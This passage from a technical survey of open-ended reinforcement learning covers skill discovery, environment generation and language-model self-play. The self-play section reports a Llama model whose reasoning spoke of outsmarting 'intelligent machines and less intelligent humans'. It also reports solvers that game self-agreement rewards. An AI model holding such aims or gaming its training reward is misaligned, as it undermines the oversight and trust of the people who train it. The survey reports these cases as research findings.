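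Meier and Mujika dropped the classifier and trained a sequence of reward functions. Each function lowers the reward for states the agent can already reach and raises it for states just beyond them, which the agent finds by acting randomly at the end of a run. In a maze where a random walk would need about $7 \times 10^{27}$ episodes to reach the far corner, their agent reached it after roughly 40 rounds. In Montezuma's Revenge, it collected the first key and reached several rooms.

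### Tying skills to distance

*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) keeps the labels but rewards the agent for how far its skills take it. The distance between two states is the smallest number of steps needed to get from one to the other. This works even when the agent sees only camera images, where pixel differences are a poor measure of how far apart two places are.

METRA learns an encoder $\phi$, which turns each state into a point in a small space, often with only two dimensions. A skill $z$ is a direction in that space. Training repeats four steps:

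1. Draw a direction $z$ and let the policy act on it for a whole episode.
2. Adjust the encoder so that the agent's movements line up with the direction it was following, under the constraint that states one step apart are at most one unit apart:

$$\lVert \phi(s) - \phi(s') \rVert \le 1.$$

3. Increase the penalty for breaking this constraint if the encoder stretches steps too far, and relax it if there is room to spare.
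4. Train the policy to increase the reward for moving in the chosen direction,

$$r = (\phi(s') - \phi(s))^{\top} z.$$

When the rewards are summed over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate positions cancel, leaving $(\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0))^{\top} z$, the net distance covered in that direction. If the humanoid needs five steps to raise its arm fully, the two poses can be at most five units apart, so raising the arm gives a total reward of at most 5. Walking steadily away for 200 steps can give up to 200. With only two dimensions, the objective is highest when the encoder uses them for whatever takes the most steps to cross, which is usually the floor for a walking robot.

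Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated robots. Only METRA found varied ways of moving around for a four-legged robot and a humanoid that learned from images, a setting in which control objectives have often done poorly. The researchers coloured the floor so that the robots could tell from the images where they were. Methods that rewarded only exploration mostly produced chaotic movement, because a robot's joint angles can be combined in a practically endless number of new ways. METRA's skills could also be used to reach goals without further training. The agent computes the direction from its current point in the space to the goal's point and follows the skill for that direction. This worked better than the alternatives on all five goal-reaching tasks.

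The four walking and running robots were judged mainly on how much ground they covered, which is close to what METRA rewards. In the fifth environment, a kitchen, the measure was how many of six tasks the robot happened to complete. METRA did well there too, but the pure exploration methods also did respectably. The evidence for METRA is therefore stronger for moving around than for handling objects.

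The method also has limitations. It measures distance as the same in both directions, so it counts only the shorter of the two journeys between a pair of states. A robot that can drop off a ledge in one step but needs 50 to climb back gets credit for at most one unit. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) points out that the total reward falls to zero when the agent ends where it began, so METRA can't reward a repetitive movement like jumping on the spot. That paper instead builds on DIAYN and supplies examples of the desired movements.

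### Is it really the distance?

Park and colleagues presented METRA as a break with mutual information. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Can a MISL Fly?*. They note that METRA's implementation enforces the limit of one unit only on average, not for every pair of neighbouring states. They show that, under this averaged limit, training the encoder approximately maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and transitions. The policy's reward amounts to a similar bound plus a term that encourages exploration. They used this analysis to build a simpler method, Contrastive Successor Features, which performed about as well as METRA on six control tasks.

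This weakens the case that a distance measure is necessary. But Zheng and colleagues found that the extra term matters for exploration, so both sides agree that DIAYN's original reward, which only encourages skills that are easy to tell apart, isn't enough.

Research since 2025 has mostly kept the distance and changed what it is combined with. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) compares METRA with two older methods that have the same reward and differ only in the limit on $\phi$. One uses the straight-line distance between states, and the other uses a distance based on controllability. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) adds knowledge of the environment's symmetries and mentions a separate version based on language. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) keeps METRA's objective for the encoder and tries to reduce the amount of experience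 needed, which Park and colleagues had acknowledged as a weakness.

METRA and Contrastive Successor Features learn skills first, then train a controller to choose among them. The Wayfarer agent, in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), does both at once, so the choices it makes in pursuing the task affect which skills it learns next. This may produce more relevant skills, but it requires a task reward.

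### Preparing for an unknown reward

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how well prepared an agent would be for a new task if it had already found the best possible set of skills by the mutual-information measure. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are the shares of time it spends in each state. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces and corners. For any reward that depends only on the state, at least one of the best policies is at a corner, and every corner is best for some reward.

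Maximising mutual information selects corners as far as possible from the average of the chosen skills. Each skill is therefore the best policy for some task, but the skills generally miss some corners, no matter how many labels the agent has. Suppose a robot can follow any mixture of three routines:

| Routine | Kitchen | Garage | Attic | Distance from the average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
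| A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.31 |
| B | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.04 |

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The best choice is to use A and B equally and never use C, because C is too close to their average. Extra labels would only produce more copies of A and B. If the task is in the attic, C is the best routine, but the robot hasn't learned it.

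The agent does get a good starting point. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the average of the skills' state distributions is the best starting distribution for adapting to the worst possible reward. They score adaptation by adding the remaining regret to a penalty for moving away from the starting distribution, again measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The agent can produce this starting distribution by picking a skill at random, with the right probabilities, and following it.

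The guarantee assumes that the agent adapts in a single idealised step, without collecting data or working out how to change its policy. It also covers any reward that depends on the state, including one for holding the left arm at 37 degrees. It is of little use to someone who only cares which room the robot can reach, because it gives arm angles equal weight.

### What counts as a different outcome

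Klyubin and colleagues treat two outcomes as different only if they produce different sensor readings for the agent. In their example, turning a page with the left hand or the right gives the same result if the agent observes only the page, but different results if it also feels its hands. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a matrix to specify explicitly which parts of the state the agent seeks to control.

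Salge and colleagues show how much this choice matters, using a grid with a box that the agent can push. If the agent can't sense the box, every square has the same empowerment. If it can, empowerment is highest near the box, because the agent can end up on the same square with the box in different places. More sensing isn't always better, because an agent that could sense its entire history of actions could tell every sequence apart, and every square would again have the same empowerment.

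In a physical robot, noise prevents the sensors from registering arbitrarily small differences, but the differences they do register may not be useful. In 2018, Eysenbach and colleagues tried choosing which differences counted by showing DIAYN's classifier only the ant's centre of mass. The ant could then earn its reward only by moving its body, and it did better on a navigation task.

METRA instead measures distance by the number of time steps needed to get from one state to another, which suits large spaces but undervalues quick changes. Flipping a light switch takes one step, so it earns at most one unit of reward, while crossing an empty car park could earn hundreds. Someone who wants a robot to learn about switches would have to use a different distance or restrict what the robot can observe.

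## Success across many generated environments

An agent that has learned to control one environment may be unable to control another. Another way to pursue general ability is to give the agent a stream of environments, each with its own test of success, and train it to succeed in a growing set of them. Each test is a small task reward, but no single test matters much because success across the whole set is the proxy for general ability.

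The designer then has to choose the next environment. A walking robot that can cross a half-metre gap learns nothing more from flat ground, nor from a ten-metre gap, where every attempt ends in the same fall. The simplest rule, *domain randomisation*, draws environments at random whatever the agent can already do, so it may spend most of the training on environments that are too easy or too hard.

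### Goals of intermediate difficulty

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, looked for goals between the extremes. They kept the environment fixed and varied the goal, usually a position to reach. If $p$ is the agent's solve rate, the fraction of its attempts that succeed, a goal has intermediate difficulty when

$$0.1 \le p \le 0.9.$$

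Their method, Goal GAN, finds such goals with two neural networks:

1. A *generator* proposes goals and the agent practises on them. A third of the practice goals come from earlier rounds, so that the agent doesn't forget how to reach them.
2. The algorithm computes the solve rate for each goal and records whether it falls in the band.
3. A *discriminator* learns from these records to recognise suitable goals, and the generator learns to propose goals that the discriminator accepts.
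4. The process returns to step 1 with the improved agent.

When a simulated four-legged robot learned to move around a U-shaped maze, its goals shifted along the maze as it improved. It learned faster than a robot with goals drawn evenly from the whole space, many of which were out of reach. Only about a fifth of its goals fell in the band of suitable goals at any time, yet it learned almost as fast as a robot given only suitable goals, which took a far less efficient search to find. Changing the band's limits made little difference as long as the lower limit was below 0.25 and the upper limit was above 0.75.

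The method assumes that if the agent can reach a goal at all, it can learn to do so reliably. When success is partly random, a version of the noisy-TV problem arises, with random successes instead of random images. For example, if a goal lies behind a door that opens at random half the time, its solve rate stays at 0.5, and the agent can keep practising it forever without improving.

Campero, Raileanu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with AMIGO*, measured difficulty by the number of steps the agent needs. In their method, AMIGo, a *teacher* network picks a tile in a grid world. The *student* has to change that tile, for instance by moving onto it or by opening a door there. If the student takes $t^{+}$ steps, the teacher's reward is

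$$r = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if } t^{+} \ge t^{*} \\ -\beta & \text{if } t^{+} < t^{*} \end{cases}$$

where $t^{*}$ is a threshold and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed amounts. A goal that the student never reaches counts as $t^{+} = 0$. With a threshold of 10, the teacher gains from a goal that takes 14 steps and loses from one that takes 6 or that the student never reaches. Once the student has reached goals in more than $t^{*}$ steps ten times in a row, the threshold rises by one.

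In some of the hardest grid worlds tested, AMIGo was the only method to obtain any task reward, though its teacher and student networks both also trained on that reward. The teacher's reward for setting a goal depends on how many steps the student takes to reach it, not on how much the student learns. The teacher gets the same reward when the student wanders for 14 steps before stumbling on a nearby tile as when it spends 14 steps fetching a key and opening a door. Because the student gets more reward for reaching goals quickly, easy goals should be mistaken for hard ones less often as it improves.

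### POET

Goal GAN and AMIGo choose goals in environments that someone else supplies. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* by Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), the algorithm creates the environments too. A simulated two-legged walker crosses two-dimensional obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. It earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the end with at least 230 points.

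POET pairs every course with its own controller, a small neural network that steers the walker:

1. Start with flat ground and an untrained controller.
2. Train each controller on its own course.
3. At intervals, let a course reproduce if its controller scores at least 200. Its offspring are copies with random changes, such as wider gaps or higher stumps.
4. Try each new course with its parent's controller, and reject it if the score is below 50 or above 300.
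5. Rank the remaining courses by novelty, measured as in novelty search but on the courses' obstacle settings instead of on behaviour.
6. Starting with the most novel course, try every existing controller on it, both as it is and after one step of training. Pair the course with the best one and check the score limits again. Admit courses that pass until the quota is full, and remove the oldest courses if there are more than 20.
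7. At intervals, try every controller on every other course in the same way, and replace a course's controller if another does better.

The limits in step 4 are a minimal criterion with an added upper limit. Brant and Stanley's coevolving mazes had to be solvable by an agent already in the population, but POET admits courses that no controller can finish yet. If a walker clears two gaps and stops at the third with a score of 80, POET keeps the course, which gives the controller time to learn to cross the third gap. This works only if the score gives partial credit, so it wouldn't work in a maze that gives only a single point at the exit.

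### What direct training could not reach

Wang and colleagues took five courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new controllers on them from scratch. They used the same training algorithm as POET, with five runs per course. The best score on any of the courses was 39.6. The walkers had learned to move forward and then freeze in front of an obstacle, because a fall loses 100 points and standing still loses almost none.

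In a harder comparison, the new controllers trained on a curriculum. Each started on flat ground, and the obstacles grew step by step towards the settings of a chosen POET course. Each controller got as many training steps as POET had spent on that course and its ancestors. These controllers often solved the easiest group of target courses, which still had at least one obstacle well beyond a standard benchmark's, but they fell short on the harder ones.

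The difference seems to come from step 7. In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET then created a version of the course with small stumps, where the walker kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET moved this upright controller back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349. The crouching controller reached only 309 with the same amount of training. About half of all rounds of transfer attempts replaced a controller. With transfers switched off, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest group.

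These comparisons favour POET because the researchers picked the targets from courses it had already solved. POET could not fail on them, while the other methods had to reach a target fixed in advance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching any particular course. The experiment without transfers is fairer because neither version had a fixed target, and it is the best evidence that skills from one course helped on another. POET also needed a lot of computing, with each run taking about ten days on 256 processor cores. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, says the original still had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation.

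### Regret

The limits of 50 and 300 only make sense for this walker's score. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, wanted a rule that would work anywhere. They treat an environment as a program with free settings $\theta$, such as the positions of the walls, and call the choice of settings *unsupervised environment design*. Researchers usually call each choice of settings a *level*. The *regret* of a policy $\pi$ on a level is the gap between the best achievable score and the score the policy gets:

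$$\text{Regret}(\pi, \theta) = U_\theta(\pi^{*}_\theta) - U_\theta(\pi),$$

where $U_\theta$ is the expected score and $\pi^{*}_\theta$ is the best policy for that level.

Suppose an agent gets one point for reaching the exit of a maze. An adversary trained only to make the agent fail will wall off the exit, and the agent will learn nothing. An adversary trained to maximise regret gains nothing by doing this, because the best possible score in a sealed maze is zero, so when the agent scores zero its regret is zero.

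Nobody knows the best possible score in a complex level, so Dennis and colleagues estimated it with a second agent. In their method, PAIRED, an adversary builds levels for a *protagonist*, the agent they want to train, and an *antagonist*, the second agent. The adversary and the antagonist both earn the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, and the protagonist tries to reduce that difference. If faster solutions score higher, then among the levels that the protagonist fails, the adversary earns more from the easier ones. For example, if the antagonist scores 0.9 in a short maze and 0.6 in a long one, and the protagonist fails both, the short maze gives the larger difference. As the protagonist masters short mazes, the adversary has to build longer ones.

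Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on hand-designed mazes. In one called Labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40 per cent of trials, agents trained against an adversary trained only to make them fail succeeded in 10 per cent, and agents trained on random mazes succeeded in none. In another, called Maze, the PAIRED agents succeeded in 18 per cent of trials and the other two groups in none.

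They also proved that the protagonist minimises its worst-case regret if all three players reach an equilibrium in which none can gain by changing its strategy alone and the adversary and antagonist jointly respond as well as they can. At that equilibrium, the protagonist will also solve every solvable level, provided that a single policy can do so and success always yields clearly more reward than failure. However, nothing ensures that training reaches the equilibrium.

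Minimising the worst regret can also be too restrictive, because some regret may be impossible to remove, as Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. Suppose a prize lies behind one of two identical doors and the agent may open only one. Choosing at random leaves a regret of 0.5, which no training can reduce. If the agent's regret in ordinary mazes is only 0.3, the adversary keeps offering the doors, and the agent never improves in the mazes. Beukman and colleagues saw learning stall in this way in experiments, and their revised objective let the agent keep learning in other environments.

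### Estimating regret from the agent's own errors

PAIRED's estimate of regret depends on how capable its antagonist is. If neither agent can solve a level, the difference is zero even when the level has a solution. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the alternative, training a separate agent to its limit on every level, takes so much computation that it restricts how many levels can be scored. The adversary is also hard to train because it places many blocks before it gets feedback on the maze. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports that changes such as a bonus for more varied choices made PAIRED competitive with simpler methods.

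The simpler methods need no adversary. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, generate levels at random and return to the promising ones. The agent already has a *value function* $V(s)$, its own estimate of the score it will get from state $s$. After each step it can compute the error

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

A level's score is the average size of these errors over the steps of an episode. The algorithm mostly replays high-scoring levels, but gives some priority to levels it hasn't played for a long time, because their scores are out of date. The error is small when the agent correctly predicts that it will fail or succeed, so the largest errors should come from levels it solves only sometimes. The method therefore resembles the surprise objectives, with the agent predicting its own score. It improved results on unseen levels in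 10 of 16 video games.

The original method trained the agent on both new random levels and replayed ones. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) showed that PAIRED's guarantee applies to the method if the agent learns only from the replayed levels and plays the random ones only to score them.

Both versions rely on random generation to produce good levels. ACCEL, from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), makes small changes to levels that have high estimated regret and keeps the changed levels if their estimated regret is also high. Starting from empty rooms, it soon produced mazes with more walls and longer routes than competing methods did. Its agents solved nearly all of a set of held-out mazes, compared with under 80 per cent for the next best method, Prioritized Level Replay. On the walker, it produced courses about as complex as POET's using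 only one agent and less than 0.05 per cent as many steps of experience.

ACCEL assumes that similar levels have similar regret. But adding a single block can seal off the exit, which reduces the true regret to zero. ACCEL can detect this change only through its estimate of regret.

### When the estimates fail

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested whether such estimates measure what their designers intended. They collected 2,500 levels for a simulated wheeled robot with laser sensors, with solve rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One common estimate, which compares the best score so far with the value function, rose slightly with the solve rate but did not correlate with how much the robot could still learn. Another, which averages the errors where the robot did better than expected, varied so much that it often selected levels the robot had already mastered.

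They suspect that the value function makes the regret estimate inaccurate. The robot sees only its immediate surroundings, so it may be unable to tell an easy level from a hard one that looks the same at the start. If it always solves the easy level but expects only 0.6 points, the first estimate puts the regret at about 0.4 when the true regret is zero.

Rutherford and colleagues replaced these estimates with a score that earlier researchers had proposed, called *learnability*:

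$$\text{learnability} = p\,(1-p).$$

The first factor is the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from, and the second is how much the agent can still improve. The table compares the score with true regret, assuming that success is worth one point and that the best policy always succeeds on solvable levels.

| Level | Solve rate $p$ | True regret | Learnability | In Goal GAN's band? |
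|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Solvable but never solved | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Rarely solved | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.0196 | No |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Usually solved | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | Yes |

The Sampling for Learnability algorithm runs the current agent on several thousand random levels and keeps those with the highest learnability. It trains the agent for a while on a mixture of these and new random levels, then repeats the search.

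The researchers tested each agent on 10,000 random solvable levels and looked at the ones on which it did worst. On those levels, Sampling for Learnability beat Prioritized Level Replay and ACCEL with the single robot and in grid mazes. The single-robot results averaged over all levels were similar for every method, so the gain was in robustness. Most methods also performed about equally well on hand-designed grid mazes, which makes the large lead reported in the ACCEL paper seem less certain.

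True regret can work well as a score, even though the estimates of it are poor. When the researchers supplied only solvable levels and scored them by $1-p$, which is close to true regret, the single robot did as well as when they were scored by learnability. The same score worked badly when impossible levels were included, because it ranked them first.

Learnability also misranks some levels. It gives zero to every solvable level that the agent has never solved, as *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* points out. Even with a solve rate of 0.02, ten attempts all fail about 82 per cent of the time, and the level then looks impossible. Learnability therefore helps with slow-starting skills no more than learning progress does. Chance outcomes cause the opposite problem, because a level decided by a coin toss always has a learnability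 of 0.25, the maximum. Rutherford and colleagues therefore restrict the method to deterministic levels with a clear success or failure.

### XLand and AdA

The AI company DeepMind ran the largest experiments of this kind. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, a simulated three-dimensional space where a program generates both the landscapes and the multiplayer games that agents play in them. During training, a filter removed tasks that were too easy or too hard for the current agent. The researchers trained agents in generations, and each new generation began by learning from the best agent of the previous one. They compared generations by score percentiles, which a later section explains. The final agents failed completely on only a small share of the held-out tasks, all of which were impossible for people too.

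A second project produced AdA, an agent that has several trials at each new task and can use what it learned in the earlier ones. The researchers chose its training tasks with a version of Prioritized Level Replay. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares AdA with human players on 30 held-out tasks that people had written. Both improved with more trials, and on most tasks AdA improved about as fast as the humans. This is better evidence of general ability than a high score on the first attempt, because AdA had to work out during the trials what each task required. But the tasks all took place in the kind of world AdA had trained in extensively.

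### Generating environments in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not settled on how to choose levels. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) keeps regret as the objective and tries to estimate it more accurately. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability instead, citing the poor performance of older regret estimates. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* trains a classifier to predict which settings are solvable. A reliable classifier would distinguish between the cases in the first two rows of the table, which learnability treats alike.

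Other work widens what the generator can vary. Most earlier systems changed the layout and kept the task the same, but *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) selects a task and a level together. This is harder because some pairs are impossible, such as a task to open a red door in a level without one. *DiscoGen* (2026) generates machine learning research problems, including some in environment design, where the starting code is Sampling for Learnability.

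A learned world model can also replace the hand-written simulator. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) applies Prioritized Level Replay to levels generated by such a model, with episodes of random length. Nobody then has to program the physics, and extra attempts may take little compute, which would help methods that test thousands of levels before training on any. But the model's mistakes can become part of the curriculum. If the model sometimes lets a robot walk through a wall, the robot will occasionally succeed in a way that wouldn't work in reality, so the level will look learnable and the robot may learn to walk into walls.

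### Breadth in name only

Every method described so far can select only from the environments its generator can produce. POET's courses have a maximum gap width and stump height, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the system can eventually reach the limit of difficulty. The walker's body is also fixed, so some gaps will always be too wide for it. Better selection would not teach the walker to climb a ladder, because no combination of POET's settings produces one.

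A larger space of levels doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because random search finds good levels less often as the space grows. Rutherford and colleagues warn that in a vast space it may rarely produce even a valid level. Editing existing levels, as ACCEL does, helps with the search but can still reach only the levels that its edits can build.

Many different environments can also require only a few different skills. A generator can make millions of mazes without loops, but an agent that has learned to follow one wall can find the exit of every one. Larger mazes take longer but require no new skill. POET's novelty measure doesn't account for this because it compares the courses' settings rather than what the walker must do on them, and courses with very different settings can require the same gait.

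Transfer offers a rough way to tell whether a new course requires a new skill or only adds variety. If a controller trained on one course immediately does as well on another as the best controller trained there, the second course only adds variety. If the controller fails at first and then learns, the second course required something new. POET collects much of this information whenever it attempts a transfer, but it uses the results to find better controllers, not to decide which courses count as different.

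Tests are more demanding when someone other than the generator's author designs them. PAIRED's agents failed in 82 per cent of trials in Maze, although the test used the same kinds of walls and movements as their training levels. ACCEL's agents did much better on such mazes, but testing agents only on mazes can't show whether they have learned anything besides how to navigate them.

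## Language models that write and solve their own problems

A language model can write any problem that fits into a short program or a line of mathematics, including problems such as sorting a list that a generator limited to placing walls and gaps could never produce. In *self-play*, a language model trains on problems that it, or a copy of it, has written. The *proposer* writes the problems and the *solver* attempts them, and one model can play both roles under different instructions. The designer still has to decide which problems are worth setting. A newly written problem also comes without a correct answer, so there is nothing like a maze's exit to show whether the solver succeeded.

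### The loop of Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had the model write Python programs, because a computer can find the correct answer by running them. Every problem consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three hidden. If a program sorts a list and returns the second item, the input [5, 2, 9] gives the output 5. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or write the program from a description and some examples. The loop runs as follows:

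1. **Propose.** The model sees a few of its earlier problems and writes a new program and input, with an instruction to make them different. (For program-writing problems, it takes an earlier program and adds new inputs and a description.)
2. **Execute.** Python runs the program. The system rejects it if it crashes, uses certain risky packages or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise the output becomes the correct answer, and the problem joins a growing store.
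3. **Solve.** The model attempts the problem several times, and Python checks each answer.
4. **Reward both roles.** The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns $1-s$, where $s$ is the fraction of attempts that succeed, but only if some attempts succeed and some fail. Badly formed responses in either role bring a penalty.
5. **Update** the model on both rewards and return to step 1.

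The only problem the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

Running each program twice filters out most random programs, which would otherwise cause a noisy-TV problem. But a program that prints heads or tails at random gives the same output twice half the time. If it gets through, the proposer receives a reward of about 0.5 for it.

### What the proposer's reward favours

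Suppose the solver has a true chance $s$ of solving a problem and makes $k$ attempts. If the proposer always earned one minus the measured solve rate, it would earn $1-s$ on average. But the rule cancels the reward when every attempt fails. This happens with probability $(1-s)^k$, and the reward would otherwise have been 1. When every attempt succeeds, there is nothing to cancel, because one minus the solve rate is already zero. The expected reward is therefore

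$$(1-s) - (1-s)^k.$$

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the solve rate that earns most:

$$s^{*} = 1 - k^{-1/(k-1)}.$$

| True solve rate | Expected reward, 2 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Best solve rate | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

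With two attempts, the formula reduces to $s(1-s)$, the learnability score used to select levels. With eight, the proposer's reward is highest for problems that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time, and with sixteen, about a sixth. Increasing the number of attempts therefore makes the proposer favour harder problems, even if an engineer only wants to measure the solve rate more precisely.

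Zhao and colleagues intend this reward to capture how much the model will improve by practising a problem, but the formula contains only the solve rate. Multiplying two six-digit numbers and tracing an unfamiliar algorithm would earn the same reward if both had a solve rate of 0.25, even though the algorithm might teach the solver a method it could use elsewhere.

A 7-billion-parameter coding version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language model raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4 per cent after training on problems it wrote itself. The best earlier model of the same size and type had reached 48.6 per cent after training on 57,000 curated problems. The mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent, although the model had trained only on programs. Larger models improved more, gaining 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion.

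The difficulty reward accounts for little of this. In tests on the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model, the full method scored 46.8 per cent, compared with 45.4 when the researchers trained only the solver and did not reward the proposer. The score was 43.8 when they removed the earlier problems from the proposer's prompt, and 43.3 when they kept only the output-prediction problems. The variety of the problems seems to have mattered more than the difficulty reward.

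Zhao and colleagues also noticed that a Llama model trained this way once wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They conclude that such systems still need oversight, even when no person has to write the problems.

### Rewarding confidence and agreement

Python can find the correct answer only when the problem is a program. For other questions, some researchers replace the checker with a signal from the model itself. An *agreement reward* pays for an answer that matches the model's other answers to the same question, and a *confidence reward* pays for an answer to which the model gives a high probability. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied both kinds. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

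The simplest agreement reward is a majority vote, in which the model answers a question many times and each answer that matches the most common one earns 1. Suppose 40 per cent of a model's answers to some question are 17, and no other answer is as common. Training then makes 17 more likely whether or not it is correct. If $p$ is the present share of the most common answer, the best policy for the next round gives it a share of

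$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p},$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the current policy. If $e^{1/\beta}$ is 2, the share goes from 0.40 to 0.57, then 0.73, then 0.84. Real training moves only part of the way in each round. He and colleagues prove that the share still approaches 1, assuming that the most common answer never changes and every update makes it more common. They call this *sharpening*.

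Sharpening helps when the model's most common answer is usually correct. If the most common answer is correct on 70 of 100 questions, but a single sampled answer is correct only half the time, sharpening can raise the model's score from 50 to 70. It also makes the model consistently give the same wrong answer to each of the other 30.

He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on the majority vote worked as well as training on the true answers, or slightly better. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied four settings across five confidence and agreement rewards, and nearly every combination eventually got worse. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 training steps, or four passes through the problems.

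The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the product of the probabilities of all the words in an answer favours short answers, so the model became too brief. Rewarding low average uncertainty over the words favours predictable text, so the model repeated itself. Majority voting and self-certainty, which compares the model's word probabilities with a uniform distribution, deteriorated most slowly.

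To see whether these rewards ever correct mistakes, the researchers trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, using a confidence reward. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it became more confident in the answer it had started with. Training on problems it kept getting wrong could still improve its answers to other problems, but the evidence comes from only two test problems. These were favourable cases, because training had already corrected both in the earlier experiment.

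He et al. still consider these rewards useful on small, specialised sets of questions, where they found no collapse. They also suggest measuring how many steps a model can train this way before it collapses, as a low-compute way to predict how much it would gain from training on true answers.

### Checking the problems instead of the answers

In the experiments by He and colleagues, people supplied the questions. In self-play, the proposer can also produce questions with no definite answer. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters more to check the problems or the answers. They put a *gate* between the proposer and the training data. The gate admits a program only if the program runs and gives the same output twice, as in Absolute Zero. With the gate off, any response in the right format enters the training data.

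The researchers combined the gate with different rewards. A *grounded* solver received a reward of 1 for matching Python's output. A *self-agreeing* solver gave 16 answers, and the reward for each was the fraction of the 16 that matched it. If twelve answers are 7 and four are 9, each 7 receives 0.75 and each 9 receives 0.25, regardless of which answer is correct. The proposer received a higher reward when the solver did badly, as measured against Python's output in the grounded version and against the proposer's predicted output in the self-claimed version.

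The experiment used Python programs and a small language of 15 operations on whole numbers, in which a program can never have two different outputs. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the small language.

| Gate | Proposer reward | Solver reward | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Self-agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
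| On | Self-claimed | Self-agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Self-claimed | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Self-agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Self-claimed | Self-agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the gate on, the Python solver's score rose from 0.14 to 0.67 without any feedback on whether its answers were correct. Some of the improvement may have come from learning the expected answer format, since 0.14 is very low for this kind of test. With the gate off, every Python run collapsed, including those with a grounded solver.

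The self-agreeing solvers collapsed because they could earn the full reward by giving the same answer every time. Pu and colleagues measured the gap between the solver's self-agreement and its true accuracy. With no gate, the gap reached nearly 1.0 within about 200 steps, meaning the solver agreed with itself almost completely and was almost always wrong.

The grounded solvers instead failed because the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on things like random ordering or how Python displays decimals, so the recorded answer was partly arbitrary. Such programs can't be written in the small language, and there the grounded solvers stayed near their starting accuracy even without the gate. They also learned little, but the test had only 150 problems, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

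In Python without the gate, self-agreeing solvers collapsed faster when the proposer was grounded than when it was self-claimed. Pu and colleagues suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner problems, so the solver can settle on a single answer sooner. This may not hold generally, because in the small language the solver ended with higher accuracy when the proposer was grounded (0.38) than when it was self-claimed (0.18).

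### A leaky gate

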